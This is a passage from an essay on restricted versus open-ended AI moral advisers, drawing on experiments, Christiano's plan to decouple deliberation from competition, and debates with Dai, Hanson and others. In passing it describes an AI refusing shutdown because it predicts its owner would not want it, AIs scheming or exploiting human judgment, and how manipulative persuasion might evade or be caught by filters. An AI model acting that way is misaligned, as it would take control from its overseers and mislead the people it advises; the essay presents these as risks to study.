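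In an accompanying experiment, 69 people forecast outcomes for a city, such as the number of applications for a grant. When they saw advice labelled as coming from an official AI and a personal one, they gave about 37% of the weight in their final forecasts to the official advice, 28% to the personal advice and 35% to their own first guess. People blended the sources instead of choosing one, so a restricted adviser could keep some influence over users who also consult its rivals. However, the researchers had written all the advice beforehand, and it consisted only of numbers, without conversation or flattery.

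### Paying to be limited

Some people will pay to restrict themselves. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 American adults and gave a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily time limits on their phone apps. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Setting limits was optional, but in the final weeks 78% of the group still had limits low enough to restrict their usual use. Over twelve weeks, the group spent 22 fewer minutes a day on social media, browsers and YouTube, a drop of 16%. Group members were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, although about four in ten would give up nothing.

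Only about 5% of the people who took the first survey were already using another app to limit their phone use. The gap between 5% and 78% may exist because the researchers walked participants through setting limits that matched their own ideals. The researchers expect the tool alone would have had less effect. They also recruited people who were not typical of American adults, during the first months of the pandemic. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) discusses requiring apps to include time limits. A chatbot could similarly include a questions-only setting that users can lock until the next day.

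Whether people would use restricted advice depends on which problems they notice. They can see that they have spent three hours on Facebook, but not that an adviser has steered them. They might more easily notice that they go to a chatbot for reassurance after every quarrel, and decide when they are calmer to stop it from taking their side.

People can also use restrictions to avoid learning the truth. Finnveden warns that they may ask AI assistants to protect them from being persuaded of views they now find reprehensible, including some that are correct, and that communities may press their members to do so. A setting that withholds all verdicts carries less of this risk than one that lets users block the conclusions they dislike.

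### Leaving together

A person who gives up a product alone may suffer because everyone else still uses it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this with more than 1,000 American college students, using choices that could have real financial consequences. They first asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it, and then how much they would need if all the other participating students at their university were deactivating too. Finally, they asked students how much they would value having everyone deactivate, including themselves.

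TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to quit the platform by themselves, and $39 to quit if the others were leaving anyway. But they would have paid $24 to have everyone quit, themselves included. For Instagram, the three figures were $47, $37 and $6. By this measure, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform had not existed. The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out.

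If a student's position when nobody uses TikTok counts as 0, the averages imply roughly these values in dollars:

| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses it | −24 | 39 |
| Student leaves | −79 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Leaving alone costs the average student another $55, which explains why people who choose individually stay on the platform. If everyone leaves together, they go from −$24 to $0, so a group could vote to leave even though hardly any of its members would do so alone. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that users and non-users together would have paid even more, $43 on average, and includes voluntary coordination among its policy options.

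However, the right-hand column shows that once the others have left, the average student would gain $39 by going back. A vote to leave would therefore need some way to keep people from returning. That is harder with AI advisers, because friends may notice that someone is on TikTok again, but nobody sees a member of a discussion group ask a chatbot for arguments at home.

Group adoption also helps only if other people's use is what puts those who leave at a disadvantage. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps and found no such trap. People valued the apps even after taking everyone's use into account. Someone reflecting alone on how to treat animals loses nothing when the neighbours consult an open-ended adviser, so for that person the adviser is more like a map app. For an ethics committee it is more like TikTok, because a member who gave it up alone would arrive with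 fewer arguments than colleagues who had spent the evening with a chatbot. The members therefore have a reason to adopt a restricted adviser together, even if each would refuse to do it alone.

Nobody has yet asked users of AI advisers these three questions. A citizens' assembly would be a good place to ask them, since the organisers could put the group's choice into effect. The students, by contrast, thought there was only about a 45% chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen.

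### Mixing restricted and open-ended advice

A restriction that leaves people some open-ended advice gives them less reason to abandon it. It also protects them less.

| Design | What users keep | What it gives up in protection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted by default, open-ended after a delay | Open-ended advice for anyone who waits | The keenest users still get all the persuasion |
| Open-ended, with a restricted adviser checking it | Open-ended advice at once | Users hear the argument before the correction, and a check of facts misses one-sided selection |
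| Restricted only at the point of decision | Open-ended advice until then | People arrive with views that open-ended advisers have already shaped |

Small obstacles can greatly reduce how often people use an AI's advice. In some rounds of their experiment, Liu and Sinchaisri made participants type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. With four characters and ten seconds, participants got the advice in 50.7% of rounds. With ten characters and eight seconds, they got it in 19.6%. But the share who tried fell only from 53.6% to 42%, so most of the difference came from people who wanted the advice but failed to type the code in time. The harder codes always came later, so boredom may also have contributed. Twenty of the 69 participants never got the advice in these rounds, while three got it every time.

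Anyone willing to wait could get past a waiting period of ten minutes or a day. In the phone experiment, people could postpone a limit, in most cases after a delay of zero to 20 minutes. The limits they set would have cut their earlier use by 53 minutes a day, but actual use fell by only 22 minutes, mainly because people postponed the limits. About half of the time they saved went to other apps. A delay on one company's open-ended adviser would likewise send some people to another company's. The delay might still help those who stayed if they used the time to form their own view, though neither experiment tested that.

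A checker would be easier to keep because the user would give up almost nothing. It could verify claims and sources and point out contradictions while the user talks to an open-ended adviser. In the earlier worked model, a restricted adviser had to reduce the chance of bad steering by more than 15 percentage points to make up for the 3 units the user lost by using it. A checker whose interruptions reduced the user's benefit by only 0.5 units would need to reduce that chance by more than $0.5/20$, or 2.5 points, to be worthwhile.

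Finnveden cites Tom Davidson's proposal to train AI to recognise arguments that persuade people equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. Researchers could train such a system on questions with known answers, and Finnveden is optimistic that its advice would also be useful in areas such as ethics, where there are no known answers to check against. If so, the system could warn people about a manipulative argument without judging its conclusion.

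But the user would have to heed the warning after hearing the argument, and a checker built on the same underlying model as the adviser might miss the same errors. Finding contradictions could also do harm. Finnveden notes, crediting Fin Moorhouse, that someone with a few wrong but firmly held beliefs may become more extreme by making everything else fit them. For example, a person who is certain that only their own nation matters could resolve every conflict the checker finds by caring less about foreigners.

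Restricting advice only at the point of decision resembles what Congress does with the CBO, whose estimates are meant to arrive before a vote. But Joyce reports that in one year, a quarter of the 291 formal estimates for bills that reached the floor of either chamber came too late. An organisation would also have to know when the decision takes place. That is clear for a vote or a verdict, but someone who gradually stops eating meat may never reach a definite moment to switch advisers.

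Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion fades, so a longer gap before the decision would restore some protection. If a committee gave up open-ended advisers six months before voting, much of the influence of any single conversation might fade, though less of the influence of what members had heard repeatedly or already defended in public. But six months without open-ended advice is much of the sacrifice that this design was supposed to spare them.

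## Can moral reflection be shielded from competition?

A committee would lose much less by giving up open-ended advice for six months if nobody could use that time to get ahead of it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed an arrangement that might give everyone this protection. AIs would compete on people's behalf, making money, keeping them safe and if necessary fighting wars, while the people worked out what they wanted at their own pace. Christiano calls this decoupling deliberation from competition.

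He contrasts decoupling with a pause, in which two rivals, Alice and Bob, agree to stop competing until they have sorted out their values and disagreements. They would have to halt economic development as well as fighting, because growth might give one of them an edge later. If they decouple instead, they keep competing but make sure the contest doesn't affect what they conclude. People can already do this a little by competing now and leaving the big questions for later, though years of competing will have changed them by then. Alice and Bob could leave the contest entirely to capable AIs, since their own efforts would add almost nothing.

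This would suit restricted advisers because the AI that competes for Alice could be as unrestricted as any on the market, while the adviser she consults about her values only asks questions. A rival who defected to an open-ended adviser would gain no competitive advantage, so the restriction would not require the trust or enforcement needed in the earlier games.

### What the competing AIs would have to do

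Alice's AI has to be loyal. If AIs with aims of their own compete best, her best strategy is to build one, and she will end up competing with it too.

It also has to gather influence before she knows what she wants to use it for. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) discusses whether this is possible. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures about as much flexible influence, which they can decide how to use later. Suppose unaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that if the humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AIs, then by symmetry each group should end up with as much influence as the AIs, so humans should keep 99%.

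Christiano does not think the assumption is strictly true, only close enough to be a useful default, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. Humans might spend less on the distant future, for example. If the AIs spend everything they have on long-run influence and the humans spend a tenth, the AIs' share of that influence rises from 1% to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.1\times 0.99}\approx 9\%.$$

Two of the other failures concern persuasion. If an AI's goal is whatever Alice wants, a rival who can't beat the AI can still try to change what Alice wants. Some values may also be easier to talk people into than others. If it is easier to win converts to "maximize the complexity of the universe" than to anything subtler, people with subtler values can't copy that strategy.

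Wei Dai doubted that a loyal AI could keep up at all. If Dai were playing chess against a superhuman AI, seeing that it was getting the better position wouldn't help unless Dai handed every move to another AI that planned directly for winning. An AI that follows its owner's short-term wishes would be at the same disadvantage against one that plans for its own long-term goal. Christiano answered that he had broader wishes in mind, such as acquiring influence that the owner still controls, and that the AI would interpret them as the owner would on reflection.

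That answer makes the AI more competitive but weakens the separation between the two jobs. An AI that acts on what Alice would want after reflection has to predict the result of her reflection, and it may be wrong. Dai pointed out that such an AI might refuse to shut down because it had concluded that Alice, on reflection, would not want it to. Christiano accepted that people might want to rule this out whatever the AI concluded. Another participant in their discussions noted that in a strange enough situation, the owner may have no settled intention for the AI to follow. The AI then has to ask, and the owner has to deliberate during the contest after all.

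The AI would then also be an adviser. If it asks Alice whether to sell a port or defend it, it has already narrowed her options to two. Restricting its reports, for instance to figures her auditors can check, would limit this influence, but she can't understand much of a fast, complicated contest from a few figures.

### Filtering out persuasion

Christiano conceded that persuasion is part of both reflection and competition. People need to talk to each other to learn, settle conflicts and stay sane, yet every conversation is an opportunity to manipulate someone. If Alice and Bob fear this, each also has a reason to become smarter faster than the other, perhaps by relying on an AI before it is safe. They could reflect separately for a long time, but then either might come back with hostile intentions. He expected the process to be messy and did not think reflection could be fully decoupled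 from competition.

He does have some defences in mind. Automated systems would examine most messages before he read them and tell him what effect the sender intended. Strangers who wanted his attention might have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability for harm. If an attacker's AI can predict that a message will mislead him, an equally good AI working for the defender can predict it too.

Dai asked how this would work against an AI instructed to talk to Christiano until it converted him to some moral theory. It would sound like an ordinary person discussing philosophy, and he and his own AI might be unable to detect a false step in its argument. Christiano replied that the defender could look for a pattern. Suppose a sincere person's remarks were equally likely to favour the theory or count against it, while the attacker drafts several natural remarks each time and sends the one that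 favours the theory most. A sincere person would make ten favourable remarks in a row by chance in only one of every $2^{10}=1{,}024$ ten-remark conversations.

But a sincere believer in the theory would also make ten favourable remarks in a row, and so might an impartial person if the theory were true. Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem, in which a defender may be unable to tell manipulation from good reasoning when the right answer depends on things other people know and the defender doesn't. He thought the problem might be too hard for civilization to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

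His main answer was to postpone most moral reflection until the fastest and most dangerous period of technological change was over. Until then, people would tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried less about whether communities could recover their trust afterwards than about whether people would really wait, since they might go on arguing online and tell their AIs not to protect them. The same defection threatens restricted advisers, and neither Christiano nor Dai offered a way to prevent it.

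### Keeping good arguments out

Lukas Finnveden warned that a filter that works can also keep out views that are right. A family that had installed such a filter in 1950 would have felt well protected, but it might never have heard a serious case for legalising homosexuality, because the filter would have blocked that case along with the propaganda.

Dai fears the same outcome. People who feel the world has become volatile may ask their AIs to guard against any drift in their values, although they can't tell drift from philosophical progress. Dai also imagined a filter that learns what an uncorrupted Wei Dai would probably say and marks anything else as a possible attack. If someone changed their mind in an unexpected direction, their own AI would warn them that mentioning it could get them blocked. Moral progress would depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought,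 and a bad filter might be impossible to repair, because anyone who proposed an improvement would look like an attacker.

Users of a restricted adviser can also install a filter, and people whose only adviser is limited to facts may never hear the argument that would have changed their minds.

Christiano and Dai disagree about how much is at stake. Dai guessed that humanity would lose more than half of the future's potential value because people failed to deliberate correctly, for example by falling for a bad idea and then having their AIs lock it in. Christiano guessed a loss of 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder ones. He thought the main danger in the first group was people's ability to lock in a view, and he was inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible. This would limit how people could act on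 their conclusions without restricting the advice they received.

### Reflection without rivals

Christiano himself raised the concern that shielding reflection from competition may also remove a check on mistakes. If people's resources don't depend on how they reflect, a community with absurd standards of evidence can put an enormous fortune into a project that nobody really likes. In the ordinary world, that community would have lost ground to people with more accurate beliefs. Christiano thought competition might halve the losses from avoidable mistakes, so by his figures, removing it could reduce the future's value by about 5%.

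Dai raises a more alarming possibility, that hardly anyone knows how to deliberate well without competitive pressure. By Dai's account, modern standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies adopted them to avoid conquest or had them imposed by conquerors. Beliefs also serve as signals, much as clothes do, so without competitive pressure to correct them, standards of reasoning may drift the way fashions do. People argue partly to win status, jobs and allies, and Dai asked what would motivate them to argue once AIs handled all that. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* similarly argues that restricting physical progress during the long reflection could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress.

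Christiano saw little evidence that such backsliding would be widespread and permanent. Dai admitted having no direct evidence that it would be permanent, since nobody can see the far future, but pointed to severe backsliding today, including friends who could not be talked out of believing that the 2020 American election was stolen. Those examples come from a society full of political competition, so they show that competition doesn't reliably keep people sensible, but we can't tell from them what would happen without it.

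Christiano would like to keep some of the discipline of competition by letting communities compete in safer ways, such as by being good places to live. Restricted and open-ended advisers could then coexist, with each town choosing which kind to adopt and people moving to the towns they preferred. But people may like living in a town even if its residents haven't reasoned well about anyone outside it, including people not yet born.

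### Holding everyone back

Under Christiano's plan, economies keep growing while people reflect. But the long reflection usually involves holding back much other change, and the economist Robin Hanson attacked it for this in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). In passages that appear in Stefan Schubert's *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* (2021), he points out that many small local choices push in the same direction and often add up, within a few decades, to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic requires coordination against a few exceptional dangers. Preventing all the gradual changes as well, for centuries, would require something so much stronger and more intrusive that it "would deserve the name 'world government'".

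Hanson also doubts that the reflection would end. People who had grown up in a static world of discussion would come to think that such a world was proper. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going forever.

His argument applies directly to a rule that everyone on Earth must use a restricted adviser. Somebody would have to enforce the rule against every downloadable model for as long as the reflection lasted. A generation that had never heard an AI recommend anything might also find the idea of it doing so indecent.

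Readers of Schubert's post disagreed about how damaging this is. Some replied that the alternatives are worse, since without a reflection AI might destroy humanity, or the economy might end up containing very little of what people value. Hanson answered that he preferred even an unconstrained economy of brain emulations, the subject of his book *The Age of Em*, to an eternal long reflection, so part of the dispute is about values. Another reader pointed out that societies changed very little for most of human history, and that many people today vote against change. This makes a static world easier to imagine, but those earlier societies did not have to suppress technologies they already knew how to build. A third reader doubted that governments could fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anything that let people live past 120.

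A better reply is to restrict far fewer changes. One suggestion was to allow changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only those that can't be reversed even in principle. The response was that hardly anything short of extinction is irreversible if any amount of effort is allowed. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. *How to Make the Future Better* similarly proposes delaying large-scale settlement of space or extraction of its resources, partly because whoever gets there first could turn a temporary lead into permanent superiority.

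Even Christiano's plan needs some restraint, because if rivals race to other stars, some of their ships will go to places from which they can never contact each other again, so they won't be able to reflect together. Christiano estimated that each year of waiting would lose about a billionth of the future's value, so a thousand years would lose about a millionth, and he expected strong global coordination before anyone left. He was less sure that ordinary humans would get much time to reflect. He had imagined ten years or more, perhaps a generation, but conceded that this might be unrealistic. His tentative best guess was that people would first reach agreements quickly, so that those who reflected slowly would not lose too much by it.

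### Letting the AIs decide

Bentham's Bulldog objects that all these plans leave humans in charge. An adviser, restricted or not, can only advise, and people ignore moral advice they find strange or inconvenient. Few people who conclude that eating meat is wrong stop eating it. If a superintelligent AI told people that the suffering of wild animals was a catastrophe, most of them would probably not care. The errors that remain after good advice will also tend to be the ones people least want to correct. A human veto over a wiser AI would be like a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Humans may also be too slow for the decisions that advanced AI will require.

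On this view, a restricted adviser's survival hardly matters, except that people who insist on one may delay the handover. Bentham's Bulldog also thinks competition will eventually remove humans from most decisions, so the choice is which AIs replace them.

But Bentham's Bulldog sets demanding conditions for the handover. There must be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming and that they are good at philosophy, which surveys of professional philosophers could help to establish. The AIs must remain willing to revise their values, but only for good reasons. Before they take over most decisions, they should be immensely more intelligent than people and have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company. Until then, humans would make the big decisions in consultation with AI. Bentham's Bulldog would also make an early handover reversible through some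 legal process, and suggests that governments could require AIs from rival companies to agree on a plan before acting on it.

William MacAskill has moved some way in this direction since the interview in which he wanted humans to keep the judgment of right and wrong. In an online exchange with Dai, he argued for preparing AIs to work on these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and for ensuring that the most important decision-makers listen to the results. He also wanted to slow AI development, particularly by pausing at about human level, and to discourage highly partisan advisers that reinforce what their users already think. Another participant asked whether he would go further and leave the philosophy to AIs. This person suggested that AIs that matched the best human philosophers on familiar problems would be no more likely than humans to go wrong on new ones, and that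 Claude already reasoned better about philosophy than the American president or the general public. Humans do worse in this argument than they would in one about an ideal long reflection, because it compares AIs with the people who would actually be in charge.

Dai answers that the only known way to tell whether an AI is making progress in philosophy is to ask people, and that an AI may find it easier to exploit human judgment than to make progress. Surveying philosophers has the same weakness, as does rejecting any AI whose moral conclusions look weird. Rejecting such AIs could also lock in something mediocre, a danger that Bentham's Bulldog discussed in an interview with Forethought. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a proposal by Carl Shulman that relies less on human opinion. Researchers would build several AIs that form beliefs in different ways, find out which does best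 on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one the philosophical questions. This is a sensible test, but the method that does best on checkable questions may not work in philosophy, where mistakes never show up.

Dai would rather stop AI development for several decades, and disagrees with MacAskill about what a shorter delay would achieve. MacAskill thinks that extra time brings diminishing returns, so that going from six months to a year is worth at least as much as going from ten years to twenty. Dai replies that several problems may all need solving. Suppose the chance of solving any one of them after a pause of $x$ years is

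$$f(x)=1-\frac{1}{2^{\,1+x/10}},$$

which is 50% with no pause, 75% after ten years and 87.5% after twenty. For a single problem, the second decade adds only half as much as the first. If four independent problems must all be solved, the chance is $f(x)^4$, or about 6%, 32% and 59%, and the second decade adds slightly more than the first. Dai made up the function to illustrate the point, so it can't tell anyone how long to wait. It does suggest that a few months of protected reflection could achieve very little if everything has to go right.

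Dai has done more than any other writer to explain how an AI adviser might corrupt people's values, but would still consult one in an emergency if its answers could be trusted. If there is no pause, Dai would want good strategic advice from AI, and would ask a sufficiently competent system what questions people ought to be asking it. Only an open-ended adviser could answer that.

*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* takes a position between those of Christiano and Bentham's Bulldog. It favours taking humans out of the loop slowly, first using AI to make many people wiser and better at cooperating. Those people might later choose to hand over decisions to AI. An attempt to align AI directly with what is good "might not fail gracefully". A restricted adviser could be useful during that slow transition, but if it never states a moral view, it can't build the track record people would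 need before trusting it with decisions.

### How much defection could an assembly bear?

If humans keep making the decisions, some of them will use open-ended advisers whatever the rules are. Suppose a 100-member assembly votes on setting aside 2% of national income for people not yet born, and 52 members would support it after reflecting with restricted advisers. If open-ended advisers lead two of them to switch sides, the vote is tied at 50 to 50. If three switch, the proposal loses by 49 to 51. A majority of 70 to 30 would still win if 19 members switched, and reversing it would take 21.

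The number of users who defect to open-ended advisers can be much larger than the number those advisers steer to the wrong conclusion. The last column of the table assumes, like the earlier worked model, that an open-ended adviser steers one in five of its users this way.

| Vote after restricted advice | Crossings for a tie | Crossings to reverse it | Share of the majority that must defect to reverse it, on average |
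|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 2 | 3 | 29% |
| 60 to 40 | 10 | 11 | 92% |
| 70 to 30 | 20 | 21 | Not even 100% is enough |

If all 70 defected, about 14 would cross, leaving a majority of 56 to 44.

The experiments by Velez and colleagues suggest a wide range for the true rate. Their covertly slanted assistant produced a shift of one percentage point, which would turn 52 votes into 51 without changing the outcome. The shift from a single openly persuasive conversation was 21 points, just enough to overturn a majority of 70 if every member had such a conversation and every adviser argued for the same side. Members who had spent months on the question would probably be harder to move than survey participants.

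The direction of the steering matters as much as the amount. If each adviser just flatters its own user, few members switch sides. If advisers mislead people at random, 5% of each side might switch, or two or three members each way, and the losses nearly cancel. But many members may use the same popular model, and a slant in that model would push them all in one direction. Such a slant might even have produced the 70 to 30 majority, in which case the majority's size would not be evidence that it was right.

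An assembly can also require the same result in two votes a year apart. Suppose 15 of the 52 supporters use open-ended advisers, and each of the 15 has a one-in-five chance of voting the wrong way. There is about a 60% chance that at least three of them will, which is enough to make a single vote go wrong. If the advisers' steering fades completely between the votes, requiring two votes lowers the chance of a wrong decision to about 36%. The second vote adds much less protection if those members keep talking to the same advisers all year.

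The assembly could tolerate a mistaken vote on the savings fund for a while. Parliament can set aside 2% this year and nothing the next, so the mistake would cost perhaps a year's contributions. But an assembly would want a larger majority than 52 to 48 before sending out ships that nobody can recall.

Open argument can increase or reduce the number of votes lost to steering. Suppose each steered member persuades one colleague who had kept to the restricted adviser. Steering two members then loses four votes, enough to defeat the proposal by 48 to 52. If instead members expose the flaw in debate and win back half of those who were steered, six members must be steered for the proposal to lose three votes. Members can expose a bad argument only if someone makes it openly, so an assembly that punished people for using outside advisers might do worse than one that let them admit it and repeat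 what they had heard.

Requiring 67 votes for irreversible decisions would make it harder to force one through by steering members. A side with 48 votes would have to win over 19 more members instead of three. But the same rule makes decisions easy to block. If 70 members had concluded that it was time to end the reflection and act, an adviser could keep it going by steering only four of them, and could do so again at every later vote. Hanson feared that a long reflection might last forever in this way.
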